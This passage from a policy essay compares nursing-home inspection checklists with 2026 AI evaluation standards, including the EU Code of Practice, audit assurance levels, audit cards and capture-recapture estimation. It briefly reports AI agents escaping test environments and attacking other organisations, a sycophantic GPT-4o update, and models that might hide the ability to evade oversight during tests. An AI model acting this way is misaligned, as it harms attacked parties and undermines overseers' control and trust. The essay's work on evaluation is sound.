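American inspectors could also notice the same problem and report it under different requirements. If staff tied a resident to a chair without good reason, one inspector might cite the requirement on restraints and another the one on freedom of movement. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that this is still a fault of the list, because the owner receives inconsistent results. That is a fair answer for a regulator, but the low American figures still partly reflect how inspectors classified problems, not only which problems they saw.

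### How a longer list could reduce agreement

The researchers based their explanation on watching 103 inspections, 44 in the United States and 59 in Australia. Nobody can keep a thousand requirements in mind, and inspectors in some states had forgotten certain requirements completely. One Midwestern inspector said they used 10 per cent of the state's regulations repeatedly and never used most of them.

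Each inspector therefore chose which items to check, depending on training and habit. An administrator told the researchers that a nurse would find nursing violations and a pharmacist would find pharmacy violations. Even perfectly careful inspectors would disagree if they checked different items. Two inspectors who each have time for 40 items can both examine everything on a 40-item list. If the list has 400 items and each inspector picks 40 at random, they will have only four in common on average. Real inspectors share some habits, so their selections would overlap more than this, but the overlap would still shrink as the list grows.

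The inspectors then had to fill in the rest of the form. A typical team agreed on the problems it had found and looked for requirements to report them under. The team leader then ticked "met" for every other requirement without reading it. In one home, the dietary problems looked so serious that the team couldn't investigate them in the time allowed. It rated every dietary requirement as met and arranged for a dietician to visit. Two weeks later, the dietician found a great number of violations.

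After a visit, Australian teams had to go through all 31 standards and list good and bad points for each, and they later explained their ratings to the home's managers. If nobody had collected evidence on a standard, the team could see it was missing and someone had to collect it. The teams also asked residents what vague words meant to them. For example, inspectors can agree on whether residents like their food even though they may never agree on what good food is.

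### Agreement on what is easy to find

Australian inspectors may also have agreed because their inspections weren't very thorough. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors did not make this check on their first visit and consistently missed such errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought Australia should copy some of these American checks.

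They also describe how inspectors assessed whether residents controlled their own money. The inspectors asked the manager how the system worked, looked at the paperwork and talked to residents and visitors. Two teams that did this would usually reach the same rating. If one team audited all the accounts, it might discover that the home was stealing from residents, and agreement would then fall because that team had done a better job.

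A study in New York State counted it as an error when inspectors did more than their instructions required. Under one procedure, inspectors were supposed to judge from a resident's chart whether a bedsore was improving. One inspector watched staff treat the sore and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators attributed the resulting disagreement to this extra work. They found it "extremely prevalent" for inspectors to report quality problems that the procedures didn't define. This is some evidence against narrowing, since inspectors with detailed procedures still found unlisted problems, but the study had no group without procedures, which might have found more.

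### Objections to the comparison

The two countries differed in much more than the length of their lists. American inspectors collected evidence for possible court cases, while Australian regulation relied more on trust and negotiation. About 93 per cent of Australia's directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. Common training and shared understanding might have produced good agreement even with a longer list. The Australian figures also come from only two states, and the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states. The Australian government, whose standards they were assessing, helped to fund the work.

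Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true". But they would be surprised if it were wrong, because their observations supported it.

Evidence from within one country avoids some of these objections. In Wisconsin, pairs of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on 11 criteria, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on these criteria correlated only 0.12 with the number of violations that government inspectors reported. The professionals, who were not the official inspectors, could apparently agree about the quality of care when they had a short list.

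In a British study of 48 residential care homes, Gibbs and Sinclair found a reliability coefficient of 0.38 with their original checklist and 0.67 after they removed the less reliable items. If they tested the shorter version on the same data, some of the improvement could be luck, because they would have kept some items on which inspectors had only happened to agree. The result still suggests that a few items that people interpret differently can make a checklist unreliable.

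### A computer-guided inspection

American regulators responded to criticism of their nursing-home inspections by making them more structured. In 2005, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for the inspections, began testing the Quality Indicator Survey (QIS) in five states. The QIS left the regulations unchanged but gave inspectors a computer program that guided them through the inspection.

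In the first stage, inspectors interviewed and observed a random sample of up to 40 residents and checked records, including those of up to 30 people admitted in the previous six months. The program compared the results with set thresholds. If the results for nutrition exceeded their threshold, for example, inspectors went on to a second stage with detailed questions about nutrition. If not, they could skip those questions.

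CMS's *Evaluation of the Quality Indicator Survey (QIS)* (2007) found no improvement in accuracy. Researchers visited 20 homes, half undergoing the new QIS inspection and half the older one. They independently assessed care using 75 indicators in areas such as nutrition and bedsores, then checked whether inspectors had reported more violations in homes with worse care. The correlation was 0.19 for the QIS and 0.34 for the older inspection. With ten homes in each group, this doesn't show that the QIS was worse, but it doesn't suggest that it was better either. Both kinds of inspection missed a great deal. In the QIS homes, the researchers found 31 instances where inspectors could have reported a problem as more than isolated, and inspectors had done so in 11.

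The evaluation did not settle whether the QIS made inspectors more consistent, because it did not compare the findings of two QIS teams inspecting the same home. According to McKnight's, a trade publication, Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that CMS had no measures or goals for judging whether the process was achieving its aims. The GAO also found that inspectors using the scripted interviews didn't consistently follow up on incomplete answers, so interviews could differ even when the scripted questions were the same.

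The structure did seem to broaden what inspectors reported. They cited violations in more areas of care in all five states, and citations rose substantially in areas that inspectors had tended to neglect, such as residents' rights and dental care. CMS had chosen experienced inspectors for the trial, which may explain part of the increase.

Infection control was the only area where inspectors were no more likely to cite homes than at the previous inspection. CMS's *Review and Status of Nursing Home Survey* (2015) reports a later comparison that fits this pattern. In 2013, inspectors cited 42 per cent of homes for infection control under the older process and 31 per cent under the QIS. For unnecessary medication, they cited 19 per cent under the older process and 31 per cent under the QIS. Both processes covered the same regulations, so an omission from the list can't explain these differences.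 The program may have drawn attention towards some listed problems and away from others, but different states used the two processes, and CMS had not analysed the causes.

### Why CMS combined the two processes

CMS stopped adding states to the QIS in 2012. Its 2015 review found that inspectors spent about 20 more hours on site with the QIS than with the older process, at a time when many states had not recovered from staff cuts. Inspectors wanted more freedom to choose which residents to investigate, and complained that the computer distanced them from the people they interviewed. CMS also had to pay for two training programmes.

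The review still found advantages in the structured interviews and in software that helped inspectors navigate more than 600 pages of guidance. It reported that the QIS reduced variability between inspectors, but gave no agreement figures.

On November 28, 2017, CMS replaced both processes with a single one. LeadingAge New York's *CMS Posts Provider Training Module* explains that the new process still relies on data, as the QIS did, but gives inspectors more say in which residents they examine. The North Carolina health department's slides, *Long Term Care Survey Process*, list a "balance between structure & surveyor autonomy" among the agency's goals. These changes were sensible responses to the complaints, but CMS's 2015 review did not report any test of whether a mixed process would make inspectors agree more.

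Unreliable inspections also make it hard to tell whether care is improving. Kramer (2016), in *The Quality Forum*, quotes a GAO report on the fall in the average number of violations between 2005 and 2014. The GAO thought the fall might mean better care, but inconsistent measurement could also explain it.

### The position in 2026

The United States still uses the combined process, and CMS's *Long Term Care Survey Process (LTCSP) Procedure Guide* (2026) took effect in June. CMS (2026) has since announced that a shorter inspection for highly rated homes will start in September, initially for about 12 per cent of all homes. PALTmed (2026), a professional association, reports that the shorter inspection covers all the required areas but samples fewer residents and takes roughly half as long. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), which campaigns for residents, strongly opposes the change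 because it expects more avoidable harm.

Australia no longer uses the 31 standards. Its new Aged Care Act took effect in November 2025, with a revised set of seven broad quality standards. The 1995 comparison therefore describes inspection systems that neither country still has.

### Short lists, observable items and recorded evidence

The researchers who evaluated the QIS thought its instructions still left too much to inspectors' judgement and recommended making them more specific and easier to use. Braithwaite and Braithwaite had complained 12 years earlier that American evaluators responded to every failure of detailed procedures by asking for more detail.

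A precise question helps two inspectors agree if both investigate it, but each question added to a long list makes it less likely that both will. The Wisconsin and British results also favour short lists. The items may not need to be directly observable, since Australian inspectors agreed well even on whether staff respected residents' dignity. None of these studies varied the length of the list separately from the precision of its items, so their separate effects on agreement are unknown.

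The requirement to give evidence for every rating may have mattered as much as the length of the list. Two reviewers of an AI system can easily agree on whether its developer keeps transcripts of its tests. They are less likely to agree on whether the developer's monitoring is adequate, but they could write down the evidence on both sides before choosing a rating, as the Australian teams did. A form with 300 detailed questions, on which an unexamined item counts as a pass, would probably produce less agreement than either of these questions.

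## The EU Code of Practice and the 2026 standards for outside evaluators

The new rules for AI evaluators are far less detailed than the American requirements for nursing homes, and most leave the choice of tests to the evaluator. They mainly standardise the conditions of a review, such as how much time reviewers have, what they may see, who pays them and what they must disclose. New York City's rules for bias audits also standardise the content, including the formula auditors must use.

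Suppose a rule gives two reviewers of the bank's chatbot 20 days each and full access to its transcripts, but doesn't tell them what to test. One tests it in Spanish and the other doesn't, so a reader can't compare their findings item by item. But if both report no serious problems, the reader knows this is stronger evidence than the same verdict after two days without transcripts.

### Four compulsory risks

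The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

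For every model in this class, a company that signs the chapter must assess four specified risks:

- **Weapons:** the model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people could become unable to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could help with sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks.
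- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code sets these topics but lets each company choose its tests. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could arise, gathers evidence, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may use benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, or experiments on how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Two companies could therefore both assess cyber offence thoroughly and produce results that are not comparable.

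One requirement does push companies towards scores. They must define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it. A company therefore can't rely only on expert impressions to make its case on cyber offence. That is reasonable, but its staff may come to spend most of their time on whatever decides the tier.

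### Risks the company must find for itself

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. They start from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples of each, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy and concentration of power. Each signatory lists possible risks, taking into account past incidents and near misses, and then decides which are systemic.

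This is much better than an "other issues" box, because the Code names a good many possibilities.

But the company can drop a risk at the second step. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, released three months before the Code, shows how this might work. A team following the Code would have seen "public mental health" among the examples and might have thought of flattery. The Code's non-exhaustive list of ten tendencies that could make a model risky includes manipulation but not telling users what they want to hear. At the second step, the company could have argued that flattery isn't specific to advanced models, since weaker chatbots flatter people too.

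The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to need updating. In a statement published with it, they recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, had the job of following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the office, so they asked for a foresight unit to do this. AI can change a lot in two years, and between reviews the search for unlisted risks depends mostly on the companies.

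### The requirement for open-ended testing

The Code requires model evaluations to include "open-ended testing" aimed at "identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This explicitly requires looking for problems that nobody has listed, and New York's law has no similar requirement.

This testing is limited because its purpose is to understand a risk that the company has already identified. Testers exploring cyber offence might well find that an agent attacks strangers' computers, as agents did in UK AISI's test in July 2026. They are much less likely to find that the same model encourages lonely users to stop seeing their friends. If the company dropped that risk at an earlier stage, the Code doesn't require anyone to explore it.

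The Code also sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing. A company could run benchmarks for 19 days, have two experts talk to the model for one day, and claim that it had complied. METR (2025) drew up a sample safety framework for companies that follow the Code, in which open-ended testing takes up one line of a list, next to items such as safety margins. A company that copied this line into its own framework would be committing to some open-ended testing, but not to any particular amount.

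The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which is easier with a benchmark than with an improvised conversation. Testers can mostly meet this requirement by keeping transcripts and repeating the prompts that exposed a problem. But a cautious compliance department may still prefer fixed tests, since nobody will question whether those are reproducible.

All of this applies to the full assessment a company carries out before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter checks at points it has chosen in advance, and these can be automated tests that don't meet the same standards. A later update gets the full assessment only under certain conditions. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so a change like that might get only the lighter checks.

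### When benchmark scores can excuse a company from outside evaluation

Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. Most of the rules on this testing set the conditions for it. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. Signatories must give them adequate access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and a record of its reasoning. Signatories must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to their tests.

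Evaluators must also have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra, but this doesn't show that OpenAI broke the Code, since 20 days isn't a requirement and other evaluators may have had longer.

A company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that it has good reason to consider safe. Three conditions apply:

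1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
3. The company knows of no other difference between the models that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

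Here benchmark scores help determine whether a company must hire outside evaluators. Suppose the earlier model scored 62 per cent on a test of general ability and 40 per cent on a set of hacking challenges, and the new one scores 61 and 40. If the other two conditions hold, the company needn't hire anyone to test the new model for cyber offence. Yet the new model may be more inclined to attack targets outside its task, which a measure of hacking skill wouldn't reveal. The third condition should cover this, but only if the company already knows about it, and the exemption removes the requirement to hire outside evaluators who might have told the company.

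Some exemption is probably necessary. There are so few evaluators that requiring 20 days of outside testing for every minor variant could leave nobody free to examine new models. The company must also allow a wide margin for errors in its measurements. The exemption would be safer if the company had to run a short open-ended comparison of the two models before claiming it, since this could reveal unknown differences between them.

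The shortage of evaluators also explains a second exemption. If a company searches early enough for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none, it may go ahead without them. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can usually delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. Evaluators with free access and no contract to answer a particular question may be more likely to notice unlisted problems than a team the company hired to study one risk. But the company sets the criteria for choosing them, and a "similarly safe" model is exempt from this requirement too.

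### What existing tests cover

The Code lists 14 capabilities that could contribute to systemic risk, including hacking, deception, working autonomously, evading human oversight and copying itself. Existing benchmarks suit some of these better than others. Cybench and METR's software tasks, for example, are directly relevant to hacking and working autonomously. Evading oversight is harder to turn into a fixed task with a right answer, because a model that is good at it might hide the ability during the test.

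The Code also mainly covers models, but many failures arise in the systems that companies build around them. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite Rismani and colleagues' count of measures for responsible AI. More than 57.3 per cent target the model, and only 3 per cent target the full system.

In the bank's chatbot, for example, the model may summarise documents perfectly while the bank's software keeps giving it a document with last year's deadline. Any benchmark that tests the model alone would miss this. The Code requires companies to consider the software that will surround the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. But a developer whose model is used in thousands of products can't foresee what each of them will do.

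Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They started with 4,259 documents, nearly all from database searches in November 2024, and found 58 that met their criteria. Almost two-thirds of these proposed a method without applying an existing one, and only 29.3 per cent dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Aerospace has had such audits since the 1960s, and its auditors use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 partly to poor integration between software, aircraft and pilots.

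These figures show where tests are scarce, but they are a crude guide to coverage. One thorough test of a whole system could be worth more than 50 benchmarks, and the search predates the Code by several months. The figures also aren't evidence of narrowing. Researchers may study models because they are easy to obtain, while a hospital is unlikely to let an outsider examine the software it uses on patients. Davis and colleagues found that access to information and resources significantly influenced how people designed audits. If access is the main obstacle, removing benchmarks wouldn't produce more tests of whole systems.

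### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

In September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. In addition, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the 21 probably have no model in the systemic-risk class, since the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would. DeepSeek and Meta are not on the list. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews (2025). Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but can do so in another way.

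The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. People using these channels don't have to follow the Code's categories, so they could report problems that aren't on any list.

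Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission's first requests asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She did not mention open-ended testing. A regulator would naturally start with conditions, since it is easier to check whether a company hired outsiders than whether they explored the model well.

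The Commission has since sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Act has exemptions for research, but the sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

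These incidents involved loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must assess, and both companies had signed. Nobody has established that either company broke the rules. If their assessments did fall short, the cause was how the companies carried them out, so adding a fifth risk to the Code wouldn't have helped.

### Levels of assurance

The Code's rules on outside evaluators mostly cover testing a model for one risk at a time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions.

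The 2026 standards start from the problem that outside evaluators now usually get non-public information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. One model may therefore get a more favourable report than another because the contracts differed, not because the models did.

Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At level 1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception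 by the company. The researchers recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The levels mostly standardise audit conditions. They should stop readers from treating a week of testing through a public interface as equal to months inside the company. But a high level doesn't guarantee wide coverage because, as the researchers acknowledge, a single audit may concentrate on one area. For example, an audit could reach level 2 on model theft without considering whether the chatbot flatters people.

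The proposal also sets out broad categories that audits should cover between them: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. The last category makes the list wider than the Code's four specified risks and should have prompted someone to look for sycophancy. Within each category, auditors check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. All of these standards already exist when the audit begins. If a company has never made a claim about flattery, the auditor has no claim to check, and best practice won't help with a problem the whole industry has overlooked.

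Brundage and colleagues try to leave room for such problems. They propose that auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods and measures and change the scope as issues emerge, because they fear auditing could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise". They also want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible. This works against that flexibility, since the easiest procedures to automate are the ones somebody has already specified. They don't report a trial of how auditors would balance flexibility with automation. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they may gain if more companies buy audits, though this gives them no obvious reason to favour one kind of audit over another.

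### What an audit card reveals

An audit card standardises what a report discloses about an evaluation without standardising the evaluation itself. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. They gave each report 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

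| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the evaluators did it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Independent review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports had no information about access, and none had a full account of it. This omission matters less for the many reports that came from developers testing their own models, because readers can assume that a developer has access. But a report by outsiders is hard to interpret without this information, because a finding of no dangerous behaviour means much less if the company's filters were blocking dangerous requests throughout the test.

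The scores measure only disclosure. A report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed its methods, and a complete card could describe a terrible evaluation. One reason to worry about this is that financial auditors who had filled in a disclosure checklist were lenient.

A card can reveal what evaluators left out if they describe their scope precisely. If a card for the bank's chatbot reads "English only, conversations of up to ten messages", a reader can see that nobody tried Spanish or longer conversations. The reader would learn almost nothing from "customer safety". Neither description makes the evaluators search more widely, although having to write "English only" might embarrass some of them into trying another language.

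Cards should also state what would make the findings out of date, such as substantial further training of the model. This would have been useful for GPT-4o, whose updates changed its personality while its name stayed the same.

### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, belongs with the rules on conditions because it sets terms between evaluators and companies. Its early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, another nonprofit that studies AI systems.

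The group behind it has since asked for more. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators, which means letting them work inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make this credible:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings.
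- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them make public where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods and access, and be able to publish after a limited period for redactions.
- Companies should not retaliate against them for unwelcome findings or for choosing reasonable methods.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

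The letter's signatories want evaluators to look at incidents and company practices as well as the models, but they prescribe no tests and would let the evaluators decide how to do this. The protection against retaliation matters particularly for open-ended review, because an evaluator who follows an odd response into an area the company never asked about needs to know that this won't end the contract.

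The demand for several organisations is most clearly relevant to blind spots. If each of three organisations has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a certain unlisted problem, at least one will find it about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If all three use the same checklist and trained in the same methods, they will tend to miss the same things, and the figure could stay close to 30 per cent. Porter and Votta's software inspectors benefited from a similar division of work. Three evaluations cost about three times as much as one, so a fair test would compare them with a single organisation given three times as long.

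Organisations that examine different things will also agree less often. A regulator who wants one answer may press them for a joint conclusion. The letter's signatories instead want evaluators to be free to explain how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. This would have suited the case of GPT-4o, where a few testers' misgivings carried less weight than good average results. It works only if evaluators also publish their methods. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether two organisations disagree because they tested different things or because one was careless.

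The signatories present embedded evaluation as an addition to other kinds of oversight, including broader access for independent researchers. That seems right, because even good evaluators who spend months inside a company may start to share its view of which problems matter.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who checks them

Rules on conditions can still influence what reviewers examine. The Code defines an evaluator's expertise by a particular systemic risk. A company that needs someone to test for cyber offence will look for a security specialist, who is much better placed to notice a new kind of attack than a chatbot feeding a user's delusions. If every evaluator has expertise in one of the four specified risks, the list will shape the review even though each evaluator is free to choose the tests.

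Price could do the same. Suppose one firm offers to run standard benchmarks in five days, and another proposes 20 days that include a week of open exploration. If the rule requires only an independent evaluation, the company has a financial reason to choose the first. A minimum of 20 days removes part of the first firm's price advantage, but that firm can still fill the extra days with more benchmarks, which need less skilled labour than exploration. Bogen warns that a narrow scope limits which harms anyone can detect. That warning therefore applies even where a rule leaves the scope open, because the client may narrow it.

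Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also recommend exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Van Rinsum and colleagues' results on who hires the auditor give this some support, though the results concern leniency, not whether auditors found fewer problems.

Brundage and colleagues would also create an "auditor of auditors" to keep standards high. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Oversight of this kind may be needed because it is hard to tell an evaluator who spent a week exploring carelessly from one who explored carefully and found nothing.

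Inspectors find it easiest to check whether an auditor completed a list, so an overseer of AI auditors could end up creating the checklist that the rest of the proposal tries to avoid. The overseer might do better to read a sample of transcripts and ask what the auditors did when the model behaved oddly, or to plant faults in a test model and see which auditors find them.

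## How to divide a review between fixed and open-ended work

The EU's Code of Practice requires some open-ended testing but doesn't specify how much, and the other new standards leave the matter to evaluators. Whoever plans a review therefore has to decide how many days or reviewers to assign to the checklist. A small model can help with this decision, but its numbers are invented and based on the assumption that checklists narrow what reviewers find, which nobody has yet shown for AI reviews.

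### The break-even share

Let c be the share of a system's problems that are on the list. A reviewer who uses the list has a chance of 0.8 of finding any listed problem and 0.1 of finding any unlisted one. A reviewer without the list has chances of 0.5 and 0.25. On average, they find these shares of all the problems:

- with the list: 0.8c + 0.1(1 − c)
- without the list: 0.5c + 0.25(1 − c)

The list adds 0.3 to the chance of finding a listed problem and takes 0.15 off the chance of finding an unlisted one. The two effects cancel out when 0.3c = 0.15(1 − c), so:

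break-even share = loss on unlisted problems ÷ (loss on unlisted problems + gain on listed problems) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = one third

A reviewer does better with the list if it includes more than a third of the problems. If it includes 60 per cent, the reviewer finds 52 per cent of all problems using the list and 40 per cent without it.

Different chances of detection would move the break-even point. If the loss on unlisted problems were only 0.05, the list would be worth using once it included a seventh of the problems. If reviewers would have checked most of the items anyway, so that the gain was only 0.05, the list would have to include three quarters of the problems. In the code-review experiment by Spadini and colleagues, the comment about empty values raised detection of that type of bug by 50 percentage points and lowered detection of the other type by 15, though the drop could be due to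 chance. If both figures are accurate, the break-even share is a little under a quarter.

So far, every problem has counted equally. Suppose instead that unlisted problems are five times as serious as listed ones, perhaps because developers have already fixed the worst of the listed ones. Weighted by seriousness, the listed problems then make up 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 5 × 0.4) of the total, or about 0.23. This is below a third, so the reviewer now does better without the list, finding 31 per cent of the weighted total rather than 26 per cent. The two approaches do equally well when unlisted problems are three times as serious as listed ones.

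The hardest number to obtain is c. A team that estimated it from its own findings would greatly overestimate it, because in this example 92 per cent of what a reviewer finds with the list is on the list (0.48 out of 0.52). Incidents and users' complaints are a better guide, since most come from people who have never seen the list. A regulator could count how many of the past year's incidents fell under an item that was on the list at the time.

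### Three reviewers

The important measure for a team is the chance that at least one member finds a problem. The table shows the results for three reviewers who work independently, assuming that the list includes 60 per cent of the problems and that all problems are equally serious.

| Who uses the list | Share of listed problems found | Share of unlisted problems found | Share of all problems found |
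|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99% | 27% | 70% |
| One | 95% | 49% | 77% |
| Nobody | 88% | 58% | 76% |

One reviewer working alone should use this list, but a team of three does better if one of them works without it. When all three use the list, the first finds 80 per cent of the listed problems, the second raises that to 96 per cent and the third to 99 per cent, so the third mostly repeats the others' work. Without the list, the third reviewer would raise the share of unlisted problems the team finds from 19 to 39 per cent.

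The mixed team's lead over the team without a list is too small to matter. If unlisted problems are five times as serious as listed ones, the team without a list does better, finding 65 per cent of the weighted total compared with the mixed team's 60 per cent. We can be more confident that giving everyone the same list wastes much of a team's effort.

Real reviewers are not fully independent, because they learn similar methods and some problems are hard for everyone to find. In the extreme case, reviewers who work in the same way find exactly the same problems. Three reviewers with the list then find 52 per cent of the problems, the same as one would, and three without it find 40 per cent. A mixed team finds 67 per cent if the two ways of working are independent of each other, and 58 per cent if their findings overlap as much as possible. Mixing the two ways of working therefore helps a team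 more when its reviewers are more alike.

Some evidence suggests that similar reviewers add little to one another's work. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites an experiment in which two inspectors were better than one at finding faults in code, but four were hardly better than two. In the model above, by contrast, the figure for independent reviewers without a list rises from 63 per cent with two people to 84 per cent with four.

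### Estimating what nobody found

Reviewers can sometimes estimate how many problems they have all missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from biology. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. With two reviewers, a problem that both of them find is like an animal caught twice:

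estimated total = first reviewer's findings × second reviewer's findings ÷ shared findings

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems. If that reviewer also found half of the rest, the 10 findings are half of a total of 20. Together the two have found 16, so about four remain. Now suppose each finds 12 and they share 11. The estimated total is 144 ÷ 11, or about 13, and they have already found 13, so almost none seem to remain.

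The second result could mean that the reviewers were thorough, or that they used the same list. The formula assumes that they work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. A shared list makes some problems easy for both reviewers to find and others hard for both. The next table applies the chances from the model to an invented system with 100 problems, 60 of them on the list.

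| Who uses the list | Both reviewers find | At least one finds | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 38.8 | 65.2 | 70 |
| One reviewer | 25.0 | 67.0 | 83 |
| Neither | 17.5 | 62.5 | 91 |

Two reviewers with the list would estimate that four or five problems remained, when about 35 did. Without the list, the estimate would still be too low, because the listed problems in this example are easier to find even for someone who hasn't seen the list.

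### Capture–recapture in software inspections

Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced the method to software inspections in 1992. They didn't know the true number of faults in any of their documents, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors broadly agreed that they did, but people who have overlooked a fault can't reliably judge whether any remain.

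In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) later tested six versions of the method on inspections of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known faults. Software professionals at NASA had read the documents separately, using their usual approach. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was satisfactory, because some were typically more than 20 per cent out and others occasionally gave figures several times too high. The version the researchers recommend allows for some faults being harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its estimates were still typically 27 per cent too low.

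*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, and improved it with a correction based on experience. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used real student projects with naturally occurring faults, and its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the field and found plenty of evaluations but too little experience of using the method in practice.

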